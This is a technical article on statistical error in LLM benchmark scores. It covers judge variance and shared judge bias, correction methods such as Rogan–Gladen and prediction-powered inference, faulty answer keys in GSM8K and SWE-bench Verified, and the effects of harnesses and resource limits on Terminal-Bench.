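Human voting can be exploited because each variant gets a different random set of votes. A single judge adds another source of variation. Averaging over three judges and five wordings makes the leaderboard harder to exploit than one based on human votes.

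The figure of 56 probably overstates the danger on a leaderboard that scores every submission with the same judge and wording, because any leniency in the judge or wording raises the scores of all 27 variants together. It is more applicable when a developer runs a public benchmark in-house and can keep changing the judge or wording until the score looks good.

The error in each variant's score is statistical and averages zero, but the error in the published score averages above zero because the developer selected that score for being high. If the leaderboard retested the winning variant on fresh matches, its score would tend to fall, unless the variant really was better than the others.

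### MMLU and a prompt that cut answers off

MMLU is a multiple-choice test with an answer key, so it needs no judge. In Messing's analysis of 200 MMLU questions, differences between questions made up about 43% of the variance. Another 21% came from questions that were harder for some models than for others, and 20% from randomness in the models' answers. The main effect of the wording of the prompt that presents each question was under 1%.

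These shares suggest how to spend a limited budget. Asking each question three times under one wording wastes two-thirds of the calls, which could go to new questions instead. Asking each question once is better, but the improvement stops when all 200 questions are in use. Asking them again under new wordings then reduces the error further. This combined strategy had half the typical error of the first one for the same budget. Its 95% intervals were somewhat too wide, with at least 98% coverage, while intervals that ignored wording had 91–93% coverage.

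Messing excluded one prompt because it cut off the models' answers. With that prompt included, wording would have accounted for about 70% of the variance instead of a small share.

Suppose a model scores 80% under each of four prompt wordings but 50% under a fifth, which cuts off many answers before the model gives its choice. An evaluator who uses only the fifth wording will get about 50% on every run, a systematic error of 30 points. Adding questions narrows the interval around 50%, and nothing in the data reveals the error.

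If the evaluator uses all five wordings, the average is 74%, with a standard error of about 6 points from wording alone. The large variance component is a useful warning, but the average is still 6 points too low. Treating the fault as random variation between wordings widens the error bar enough to cover this error but doesn't correct it. The evaluator should look at the answers, find out why one wording gives different results, and then fix that wording or leave it out. Capote and colleagues gave similar advice about the thorium samples that had absorbed water.

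The model also requires leaving the prompt out, because it assumes that the wordings are interchangeable, with none systematically better than the rest. In practice, many evaluators use only one wording and can't tell whether it is a good one. Messing cites earlier research in which formatting choices alone changed accuracy by up to 76 points. Paraphrases written by a language model may also resemble one another more than prompts written by different people would, so a test based on them can understate the effect of wording.

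How a scoring program handles unreadable output can also shift the result by several points, and running the judge again wouldn't reveal the shift. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), one judge marked 210 responses against a checklist, and software couldn't read some of its verdicts. The judge's pass-or-fail decisions were right for 92.8% of the responses with readable verdicts. Over all 210 responses, the figure falls to 85.2% if an unreadable verdict counts as a rejection and to 79.5% if it counts as an error.

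### Strict and lenient judges in a German benchmark

Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) at the Berlin company Bundesdruckerei compared judges on a benchmark for the German public sector in *MÖVE*. They tested 39 models on tasks such as summarizing legal documents and answering questions about them. GPT-4o Mini is the judge throughout the benchmark.

To test its consistency, one judge model marked 200 answers per task ten times each. Three judges, GPT-4o Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3, then marked the same 200 answers for each measure. On a scale from 0 to 1, the single judge's marks for the same answer had a standard deviation of 0.043 to 0.054. The marks of different judges had a standard deviation of 0.100 to 0.221, two to four times as large. Messing's formula adds variances, and these differ by a factor of about 5 to 17.

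An evaluator who checks a judge only by running it again will therefore miss most of the variation. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* notes that repeating a judge under a fixed prompt measures only the randomness in its output, not the effect of wording. In an early pilot for that study, the judge scored 20 responses twice and gave identical scores both times. To measure the effect of wording, an evaluator has to rephrase the instructions while keeping the responses and the checklist the same, and even three phrasings give only an imprecise estimate.

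The judges in the German study differed partly in how strict they were overall. On faithfulness, which measures whether the source text supports an answer, Mistral Large 3's scores averaged 0.898 and GPT-4o Mini's averaged 0.823. GPT-4o Mini was the strictest of the three judges on 90% of the answers. It marked an answer as unfaithful unless the source stated the link explicitly, while Llama accepted reasonable inferences.

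The judges also disagreed about which answers were better, so they differed in more than strictness. Dalerci and colleagues report rank correlations between judges of only 0.43 to 0.68, where 1 would mean the same order. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement on the marks themselves, and 0.67 is the conventional minimum for acceptable reliability. Only the factual correctness of answers to questions reached it, with 0.68. For the factual correctness of summaries, alpha was 0.55, as judges have more room to differ about what counts as accurate in a summary.

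Disagreement about individual answers largely averages out over a whole benchmark, but the gap of 7.5 points in strictness on faithfulness does not.

Dalerci and colleagues think that strictness may suit public administration, where an answer shouldn't go beyond its source, so a stricter judge isn't necessarily worse. On that view, GPT-4o Mini and Llama measure different things, explicit support and reasonable support, and their average measures neither. An evaluator could reduce the judge variance by deciding which kind of support matters and writing it into the instructions. The remaining variance may be hard to remove, since people also disagree on such tasks, with alphas typically between 0.4 and 0.7.

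A shared judge distorts the ranking of models less, provided it is equally strict with all of them. Dalerci and colleagues found no significant bias among judges toward answers from their own model. But they had only 40 answers from each judge's model, so the test could have missed a modest preference. All three judges gave Mistral Large 3 the highest marks for factual correctness, which is some evidence that its first place in summarization doesn't depend on the choice of judge. The researchers advise reading the ranking as broad tiers for most other positions.

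### When judges share a bias

If two judges label 90% and 84% of the same answers safe, at least one of those safe rates is wrong. The disagreement doesn't show which one, and both could be wrong, as with the two laboratories without an anchor.

Agreement among judges can be more misleading, because it makes the error bar smaller. Judge models learn from similar text and may make similar mistakes. Three of them might all rate a polite answer as safe when it contains dangerous instructions. Their ratings would then be close, so the estimated judge variance would be small even though the average was too high.

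Suppose each judge's leniency has a standard deviation of 4 points, so its variance is 16. Half of that variance comes from a bias that all judges share, and the other half is independent. Comparing judges reveals only the independent half, which averaging reduces. The shared half stays:

| Number of judges | Standard error estimated from their disagreement | Actual standard error |
|---|---|---|
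| 3 | 1.6 points | 3.3 points |
| 12 | 0.8 points | 2.9 points |
| 100 | 0.3 points | 2.8 points |

With three judges, the reported error is half the actual error, and with a hundred it is about a tenth. The gap widens because each added judge lowers the reported error far more than the actual error, which falls only slightly.

Choosing judges from different developers may reduce the bias they share, but none of these experiments measures how much remains. The checklist study used one judge from one model family, so it couldn't examine errors shared within a family. The German study used judges from three companies and measured only how much they differed. Messing acknowledges that the method measures how stable a result is, and that measuring how close it is to the truth requires an external reference such as human labels.

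## Grader bias and wrong answer keys: correcting scores against checked labels

Human labels can provide a reference that comparing judges with each other does not. People and the judge mark the same sample of answers, and the differences show roughly how often the judge is wrong. Evaluators can then correct the judge's marks on the unchecked answers.

### The correction formula

A judge can reject right answers and accept wrong ones. Let s be the true-pass rate, the share of right answers that the judge passes, and f the false-pass rate, the share of wrong answers that it passes. If the model's true accuracy is θ, then

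observed rate = s·θ + f·(1 − θ)

The two terms are the right answers and the wrong answers that the judge passes. Solving for θ gives

θ = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied it to language-model judges.

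Suppose a judge passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and passes 60% of a model's answers overall. The model's true accuracy is then (0.60 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30), or 50%. This judge's two kinds of mistake cancel when the true accuracy is 75%. Models below that level score too high and models above it score too low, so a true difference of 10 points between two models appears as only 6. The error has a fixed part and a part proportional to the score, and Peelle's puzzle showed that the two should be kept separate.

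Some judges give marks on a scale instead of passing or failing an answer. For these, *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) fits a straight line that predicts the human mark from the judge's mark. It sets priors on the line's offset, its slope and the scatter around the line, then updates them using the human-marked anchors. The priors for the offset and slope are centered on 0 and 1, the values for a judge that agrees with people on average.

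### How a small checked sample widens the interval

The evaluator has to estimate the judge's true-pass rate s and false-pass rate f. Suppose people check 200 answers and find 100 right and 100 wrong. The judge passed 90 of the right answers and 30 of the wrong ones. With a uniform prior on each rate, the posterior is Beta(91, 11) for s and Beta(31, 71) for f. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) also uses uniform priors for its judges.

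If the judge also passed 600 of another 1,000 answers, the posterior for the observed rate is Beta(601, 401). The evaluator draws a value from each of the three distributions, puts them into the formula, and repeats this thousands of times. The results center near 50%, and the middle 95% run from about 39% to 61%. The usual interval around the uncorrected score, 57% to 63%, is much narrower and doesn't include 50%.

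A formula gives nearly the same uncertainty without simulation:

variance ≈ [q(1 − q)/n + θ²·s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − θ)²·f(1 − f)/m₀] / (s − f)²

Here q is the observed rate, n is the number of answers that only the judge marked, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of right and wrong answers that people checked. In the example, the standard error is 5.2 points, and more than half of the variance comes from the false-pass rate. If the judge marked a million answers, the standard error would still be 4.6 points, because the last two terms depend on the checked sample.

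With only 20 checked answers in the same proportions, the interval would cover nearly the whole range from 0 to 100%. The judge's true-pass rate could plausibly be as low as about 60%, and an observed pass rate of 60% would then mean that every answer was right. Its false-pass rate could plausibly be as high as about 60%, and the same observed rate would then mean that every answer was wrong.

Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 judged answers and 200 checked ones with the same error rates, repeating the simulation 10,000 times at each of 21 values of the true accuracy. The usual 95% intervals around the judge's raw score had almost zero coverage at most values, while the corrected intervals had close to 95% coverage at all of them. They also tested the correction on Chatbot Arena votes for six models, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. Coverage was 95–99%, but the intervals were 18 to 27 points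 wide.

### When human marks alone are better

The checked sample also measures the model directly. In the example, people found that 100 of 200 answers were right. If they picked the 200 answers at random, the human marks alone give an estimated accuracy of 50% with a standard error of 3.5 points. The corrected score has a standard error of 5.2 points, so the evaluator would have done better to ignore the judge.

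Lee and colleagues found that if a judge is equally good at recognizing right and wrong answers, it must be correct at least 85% of the time for the correction to beat human marks alone. That threshold assumes the judge can mark unlimited answers for free and applies to the most favorable case, a model with 50% accuracy. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark for judges.

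*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) made the same comparison with eight models that judged one another's answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Only 6 of the 56 pairings would need fewer human labels with the correction than with direct marking of a random sample. On MMMU-Pro, which adds images, no pairing saved labels.

Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but calibrating it would take about four times as many human labels as checking GPT-5.5 directly. GPT-5.5 had answered 80.5% of the questions correctly, so a judge that passed every answer would have been right 80.5% of the time. The best pairing was GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, which needed about 30% fewer labels than direct checking. These figures are ideal because they assume that evaluators can choose how many right and wrong answers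 to check, although nobody knows beforehand which answers are right. To find 100 wrong answers from a model that is right 90% of the time, people would have to check about 1,000 answers.

Evaluators can also improve how they choose the answers that people label. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the model's stated confidence, then sampled each group in proportion to its size. With 200 labels, the typical error was 2.5 points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample. This works even if the stated confidence is too high, as long as answers with higher confidence are right more often. Taking equal numbers from each group raised the error to 4.6 points, because most answers were in the high-confidence groups.

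### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen estimator uses the checked answers only to learn the judge's error rates, and ignores what they reveal about the model's accuracy. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses both. It starts from the judge's score on the unchecked answers and subtracts the judge's average error on the checked ones:

estimate = judge's rate (unchecked) − [judge's rate (checked) − human rate (checked)]

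In the example, the judge passed 60% of the checked answers and people passed 50%. The estimate is therefore 60% minus 10 points, or 50%.

A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the estimate relies on the judge:

estimate = human rate (checked) + λ × [judge's rate (unchecked) − judge's rate (checked)]

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. PPI++ uses the λ that minimizes the variance, about 0.52 here. If the judge is poor, λ falls towards 0 and the estimate relies more on the human marks, whereas the Rogan–Gladen estimator divides by a number close to zero.

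All the methods give 50% in the example, with different standard errors:

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 5.2 points |
| Human marks alone | 3.5 points |
| PPI | 3.4 points |
| PPI++ | 2.9 points |

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that in large samples PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. They also proved that no standard method does better than PPI++ for right-or-wrong marks. In their simulations with judges that were correct 60% of the time, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

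They then used Chatbot Arena votes on three pairs of models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and 10% of the votes as the checked sample. PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 points wide and had about the right coverage. Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, so they excluded few possible values. In three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, intervals around the judge's raw score never contained the human result.

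Even PPI++ gains little from a weak judge. In this experiment, s − f ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. By Chen and colleagues' formulas, PPI++ would give an interval about 1% narrower than human marks alone at 0.14 and about 10% narrower at 0.46.

Rogan–Gladen is better when the checked answers come from a different source. Suppose people checked answers from an older model with 25% accuracy, and the judge has the same error rates as before. The judge would have passed 45% of those answers, overstating their accuracy by 20 points. PPI subtracts these 20 points from the new model's 60% and gets 40%, although the true accuracy is 50%. Rogan–Gladen still gives 50%, because it uses separate error rates for right and wrong answers. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in simulations where the accuracy of the checked sample ranged from 25% to 75%.

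*Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) found that tuning λ in PPI++ makes the estimated variance too small when there are 40 or fewer checked answers, so it fixed λ at 1. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports that coverage falls if evaluators have the judge mark more answers without checking more of them. It also found that letting the judge reason at greater length, up to 3,000 words, increased its bias on ProcessBench, a test of finding mistakes in mathematical reasoning.

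### How grader bias changes with the exam, the model and the writing style

Reusing a judge's error rates saves labels only if those rates stay the same. Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, using two university exams in which two human graders marked every student. On a 35-point computer vision exam taken by 570 students, the two human totals differed by 2.61 points on average. The best AI grader, Gemini 3 Flash, differed from the average of the two human totals by 1.64 points.

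That comparison favors the AI, because averaging two people cancels some of their errors. If human errors are independent and follow a bell curve, a third equally good person would differ from the average by about 2.3 points. Gemini 3 Flash still does better than that. In a test designed for this comparison, it was about half a point more accurate than a human grader. GPT-5.5 was about as accurate as a human, and Claude Opus 5 was about a point worse.

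The average signed error shows whether a grader is too generous or too harsh. On the vision exam, GPT-5.4 marked too low by 4.45 points and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B by 7.35. On a machine learning exam worth about 65 points and taken by 1,038 students, 15 of the 17 open-weight models marked too high, one of them by 9.52 points. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B was the least accurate of the 17 on the vision exam but tied for most accurate on the machine learning exam. Across all 17, accuracy on the two exams was essentially uncorrelated (−0.07), so checking the models on the vision exam would not have helped correct their marks on the machine learning exam.

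A short preamble telling graders to be harsh and never give partial credit caused 14 of the 17 open-weight models to fail badly at grading the vision exam. On the machine learning exam, it made seven of them more accurate because it offset their overly generous grading.

A grader's average error can also hide its errors on particular questions. Under the harsh preamble, GLM-4-32B gave 273 of the 570 students zero on the first question. Gemma 3 27B gave no zeros on that question, yet its average error on the exam total was larger (11.55 points compared with 9.66). Correcting these two graders would require different adjustments to each question. Habibullah and colleagues instead reduced the bias by training five small models on about 3,900 graded examples from both exams, which made the models at least as accurate as a human grader.

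Writing style can also change a judge's marks. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked four judges whether 3,822 responses supported a stereotype, then asked again after adding typos or slang or removing punctuation. At a realistic level of noise, these edits changed between 0.7% and 12.3% of verdicts, depending on the judge and the kind of noise. Most of the changed verdicts went from neutral to biased, a shift up to 120 times as common as the reverse. Two models with the same views could therefore get different bias scores because one writes less formally.

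Evaluators also worry that judges favor their own answers. Choi and colleagues cite 2024 research that found this preference, and they kept models from judging themselves in their experiment. Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026) found no sign of it in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*. They had two people mark 400 short answers that Gemini 2.5 Flash had also graded, half from Gemini 2.5 Flash itself and half from GPT-4o. The two people agreed with each other on 97.5% of the answers, and Gemini agreed with them on 98.8% and 96.2%. Agreement was about the same for both models' answers.

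This is reassuring for short answers when the grader has a reference answer, but agreement rates can't rule out favoritism. A grader that accepted five of its own wrong answers and rejected five of GPT-4o's right ones would have the same agreement rate for both models. Evaluators should compare true-pass and false-pass rates across models instead. This check didn't include open-ended answers, which leave more room for preference.

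### When the correction reverses a comparison

If a judge has the same error rates for two models, it will usually rank them correctly. Suppose instead that models A and B are both 70% accurate and the judge passes 90% of right answers from either. It passes 30% of A's wrong answers but 40% of B's, perhaps because B writes more persuasively. A then scores 72% and B scores 75%. If the evaluator corrects both scores with A's error rates, A gets 70% and B gets 75%. The false gap grows from 3 points to 5 because the formula divides the gap by s − f, which is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6.

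Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much worse case with real models. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Two judges estimated the difference, given here in points with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
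| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, separate samples | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

The raw scores ranked the wrong model higher, and the shared correction made the error larger. For Mistral Large, s − f was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but gave intervals too wide to be useful. Only PPI++ ranked the right model higher, and it overestimated the difference by about 9 or 10 points. Gemma 4 also graded Gemma 3 too low, so this bias was not favoritism towards its own family.

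Fiedler recommends reporting s − f for each model and how much it differs between models. A large difference is a good warning against a shared correction, but a small one doesn't make that correction safe. On mathematics questions, the two models' true accuracy differed by only 0.3 points, and the judges' error rates didn't clearly differ between the models. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 or 5.7 points behind, depending on the judge, and both intervals excluded zero.

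Checking a new sample for every model is expensive. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) uses past human evaluations of other models to estimate how far a judge's scores tend to be from human ones, then allows for an error of that size in the new model's score. Across 73 models, its 90% intervals all contained the human win rate and were typically 6.7 points wide. Intervals around the judge's raw scores contained it for only 19%. The method assumes that the new model resembles a random draw from the earlier ones, so it could fail for a model that writes in an unfamiliar style.

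### Wrong answer keys

An answer key can be wrong too. A wrong entry penalizes the models that answer correctly, which can change their ranking.

GSM8K is a widely used set of grade-school math problems. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 5% of its questions are invalid because of ambiguous wording, a wrong answer key or faulty grading. After other researchers revised the benchmark, DeepSeek-R1 moved from third lowest to second place among the models compared.

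A few faulty questions can reverse the ranking of two models when every model scores near the top. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, of which 50 have wrong keys. Model A answers every question correctly and scores 95%. Model B gets 20 of the valid questions wrong but happens to match the wrong key on 30 of the faulty ones, so it scores 96%. With the faulty questions removed, A scores 100% and B about 98%.

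Truong and colleagues use patterns in models' answers to find faulty questions. Using an average score to summarize ability assumes that a single ability determines the results. If so, the chance of answering any question correctly should rise with that ability, as in NIST's model of question difficulty, and models that score higher overall should tend to do better on each question. If strong models fail a question more often than weak ones, its key may be wrong. The researchers combined three statistics of this kind because each missed some faulty questions.

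Experts reviewed the questions that the method flagged in nine benchmarks. In the benchmark where the method was most accurate, 84% of the flagged questions had real flaws. The rest may be sound, so deleting every flagged question without review could remove good ones. The method relies on differences between strong and weak models, so it can't detect a fault that makes every model fail. It can also flag a valid question that tests a different skill from the rest of the benchmark.

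Some of the flaws are trivial. Stanford HAI's article about the research, *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025), gives an example in which the answer key had "$5" and the grader rejected "$5.00" and "5 dollars". The article also says that as many as one in twenty benchmarks are invalid, but Truong and colleagues give the 5% figure for questions in GSM8K.

Programming benchmarks use tests instead of an answer key. To build SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI had three experts independently review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. It later audited 138 of the 500 that its model o3 didn't solve consistently. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests that reject working solutions, according to OpenAI's *为何 SWE-bench Verified 已无法衡量前沿编程能力* (2026), the Chinese version of its February statement on why the benchmark no longer measures frontier coding ability.

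That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved all 500 problems correctly could therefore score as low as 84%. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, and the flawed tests may explain part of the slowdown.

Dividing every score by 0.84 would be the wrong correction because the tests' error rates differ between models. OpenAI also found that models may have seen the problems and their solutions during training, and a model that has seen the original solution could pass a flawed test by reproducing it. The audit also covered only problems that o3 often failed, so it was unlikely to find tests that accept wrong solutions.

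OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI has since audited that benchmark as well, using software that examines models' failed attempts for signs of a faulty task.

### When the human labels are wrong

Each of these corrections treats the checked labels as correct, but people make mistakes too. On the vision exam, the average difference between each pair of human graders ranged from 0.85 to 3.55 points. Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024), in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, found that experts agreed with one another more than crowd workers did, by 0.1 to 0.4 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Expert labels therefore seem to be a better reference, although people can agree and still be wrong.

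Even careful reviewers' mistakes can make a perfect judge look inaccurate. Suppose a model is 90% accurate, and people accept 95% of its right answers and 5% of its wrong ones. They mark 14% of all the answers wrong, but about a third of those (4.5% of all the answers) are actually right. A perfect judge passes these, so the evaluator concludes that it has a false-pass rate of 32%. The Rogan–Gladen correction then changes the judge's accurate score of 90% to 86%, the share of answers that people accepted, so it reproduces their mistakes.

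If evaluators know how often people make each kind of mistake, they can apply the same formula to the human marks. Choi and colleagues show that evaluators can then also recover the judge's true error rates, provided that the judge's mistakes are independent of people's. If nobody knows how reliable the people are, one mark per answer isn't enough to determine the model's accuracy. Evaluators then need repeated marks, experts who settle disagreements, or further assumptions.

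*A Tale of Two Error Categories* treats the true label of each answer as uncertain. Under the paper's prior, an answer has a 62.5% chance of being right if two of three people pass it and one fails it, and an 87.5% chance if all three pass it. Disputed answers then have less influence on the judge's estimated error rates.

Latent class models work without trusted labels. They treat the correctness of each answer as unknown and estimate it together with every grader's error rates. With three independent graders, each answer has one of eight patterns of passes and failures. The frequencies of these patterns provide seven independent numbers, enough to estimate the tested model's accuracy and two error rates for each grader. Two graders provide only three numbers for five unknowns. The evaluator also has to assume that the graders are better than chance, because swapping "right" and "wrong"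 throughout would explain the marks equally well.

*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) uses such a model for repeated marks from language models. It allows the marks on the same answer to be correlated, since a judge that misreads an answer once may do so again. The researchers fitted the model without human labels, then compared the results with human labels. In the 35 settings where the judge was better than chance, the model's intervals contained the false-pass rate in 31 and the rate of rejecting right answers in all 35. In the other seven settings, where the judge was no better than chance, the method failed.

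If all the graders make the same mistake, a latent class model will usually treat it as the truth. Three experts had approved each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, and a latent class model fitted to their votes would probably have rated the problems as reliable. OpenAI found the flawed tests by examining problems that a strong model kept failing, evidence the experts didn't have when they voted.

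## Harness, hardware and evaluator: Terminal-Bench 2.0 and GPQA-Diamond

Two organizations can give the same model the same questions, grade its answers perfectly, and still get different scores if one gives the model better tools, more memory or more time. This matters most on agentic benchmarks, where a model works on a computer over many steps. Each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 consists of an instruction, an isolated computer environment and a script that tests the result. According to Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench*, evaluators report scores for a combination of model and harness because the harness can affect the score so much.

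### Three intervals for one score

Messing's *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* also reanalyzes 22,198 attempts at these tasks by 17 models under six harnesses. Messing ranked the models by their scores under one harness, Terminus 2, and compared three 95% intervals for each. The leaderboard's published interval reflects only the variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks. A wider interval also includes variation from the choice of tasks. The widest adds variation due to a harness suiting some models better than others. Messing estimated the standard deviation of this added variation at 3.5 points, using the same kind of statistical model that he used for judges.

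The 17 models form 16 neighboring pairs. The published intervals separate four of these pairs, and the widest intervals separate none.

To see how much each source adds, suppose a model solves 60% of the tasks, averaged over five runs, and the question and run variances are equal, as in Wang's simple model:

| What could have been different | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The runs | 1.6 points | 57% to 63% |
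| The runs and the tasks | 4.0 points | 52% to 68% |
| The runs, the tasks and the harness | 5.3 points | 50% to 70% |

The narrow interval is right for a developer who changes a model and reruns the same tasks to check for regressions, or for an outside group trying to reproduce a published score with the same harness. A company that buys a model and its harness as one product can also ignore harness variation, but it needs the second interval because its own work won't consist of those 89 tasks. Claims about the model alone, such as that it is better at command-line work than a rival, need the widest interval.

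More tasks and runs would do little to support such a claim. If each model's score has a standard deviation of 3.5 points across harnesses, the difference between two models has a standard error of 3.5 × √2, or about 5 points, even with unlimited tasks. The gap would have to be about 10 points to be significant. Testing both models under six harnesses and averaging would reduce the standard error to about 2 points.

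Neighbors in a ranking of 17 models are bound to have similar scores. Two models 20 points apart would still be clearly different, so the leaderboard remains partly informative after the reanalysis.

### What benchmarks and developers report

Many published intervals are of the narrow kind. Messing found that SWE-bench and Tau-bench, a test of agents that use tools, report no interval at all. MLE-bench and PaperBench, which test machine-learning engineering and the replication of research papers, report the standard error across reruns, as does the evaluation company Vals AI. In the system cards that accompany its models, OpenAI resamples a model's attempts at each problem but keeps the problems fixed, which it acknowledges "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals". The intervals for AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena do account for the choice of questions or matches.

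Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) gives most benchmark scores as averages over five trials, with no interval. One exception is Terminal-Bench 4.0, a later version with 66 tasks, on which Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% over 990 attempts, 15 per task. The card gives standard errors of 1.6 to 2 points for the models tested. The usual formula with n = 990 gives √(0.558 × 0.442/990), or 1.6 points, so Anthropic apparently treated each attempt as if it were on a different task. If the question and run variances are equal, the standard error should be about 1.1 points for the same 66 tasks and 4.5 points for the wider population of tasks.

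For Terminal-Bench-Science, which has 70 tasks from scientific research, the same card gives standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points. Anthropic explains that these are larger because a given model solves two-thirds of the tasks either at least 80% or at most 20% of the time. This is a good reason for a large standard error, but it doesn't justify the 1.6 points given for Terminal-Bench 4.0. That figure would be right for new tasks only if all the tasks were about equally hard for the model, and Terminal-Bench's maintainers describe "a wide spread of difficulty". The two standard errors probably cover different sources of error, although the card presents them in the same way.

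### Harnesses that suit one model and not another

The effect of a harness on scores depends heavily on the model, so the choice of harness can change how models rank. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports results for four models under four harnesses on all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2. Averaged over the models, the best harness, Pi CLI, was only 1.3 points ahead of the next one, OpenCode. But MiniMax scored 18 points higher with OpenCode than with a third harness, DeepAgents, while DeepSeek had its best average with DeepAgents.

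Such effects can reverse a ranking. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compared Claude and GPT models on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. Claude did better than GPT in a harness called OpenHands and worse in three others, by as much as 30 points in PI. GPT never got its highest score in OpenAI's own harness, Codex, and Claude did better on these tasks in OpenHands than in Anthropic's own Claude Code.

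Some reported harness effects may be ordinary rerun error. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) points out that earlier comparisons hadn't measured whether changing the harness moves a score more than rerunning the same one. In one of its examples, a public terminal benchmark lists a model at 52.1% under one harness and 57.8% under another. If each score came from a single run on 89 tasks, two runs of the same harness would typically differ by about 5 points, so the 5.7-point gap would be weak evidence of a harness effect. The researchers did find real effects in particular combinations, but which harness scored higher depended on the model. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, for example, one harness beat another by 14 points over two runs.

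*MedicalHarness* (2026) separates these effects with a decomposition like Messing's, applied to models and harnesses on medical tasks. Every model has to run under every harness more than once, because a single run of each combination can't show whether a high score came from a harness that suits the model or from luck.

Leaderboards rarely have such a balanced design. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, found that on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, the same model's scores differed between harnesses by much more than most of the published standard errors. But the submitting teams chose their own harnesses. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) adds that the teams had different engineering budgets, so public results can't show which part of a harness makes the difference. In one of its examples, Grok 4 scored 14 to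 16 points higher on SWE-bench Verified with a harness from its developer, xAI, than with the academic SWE-agent.

That paper supports using one fixed harness to compare models and disclosing which one was used. Fixing the harness removes one source of variation from the ranking, but any advantage the harness gives a particular model remains as a systematic error. On the 63 tasks above, choosing OpenHands would have put Claude first, and choosing PI would have put GPT first.

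A harness can also lower a score by being slow. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the repaired version, Buchanan and colleagues found that switching from Codex to Terminus 2 lowered an OpenAI model's accuracy by up to 29.9 points. Giving each task a larger budget closed the gap, so they concluded that the model had lacked time rather than ability.

### Memory and time limits

According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, eight tasks in the earlier version had such tight limits on time, processor or memory that valid approaches, including the benchmark's own reference solutions, couldn't finish consistently.

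Anthropic noticed the problem when its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the public leaderboard. Its software killed a task's environment as soon as the environment exceeded the recommended memory, while the leaderboard's provider allowed brief excesses. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic's engineers ran the same Claude model in the same harness under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit.

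Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks under strict enforcement to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources. The score hardly changed, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limits entirely cut errors by another 1.6 points but raised the score by almost 4, so at least 2 points of that increase must have come from something other than fewer crashes. With more memory, the agent could install large software packages and run heavier tests, which let it solve tasks it couldn't solve before. The score was 6 points higher without limits than with strict enforcement.

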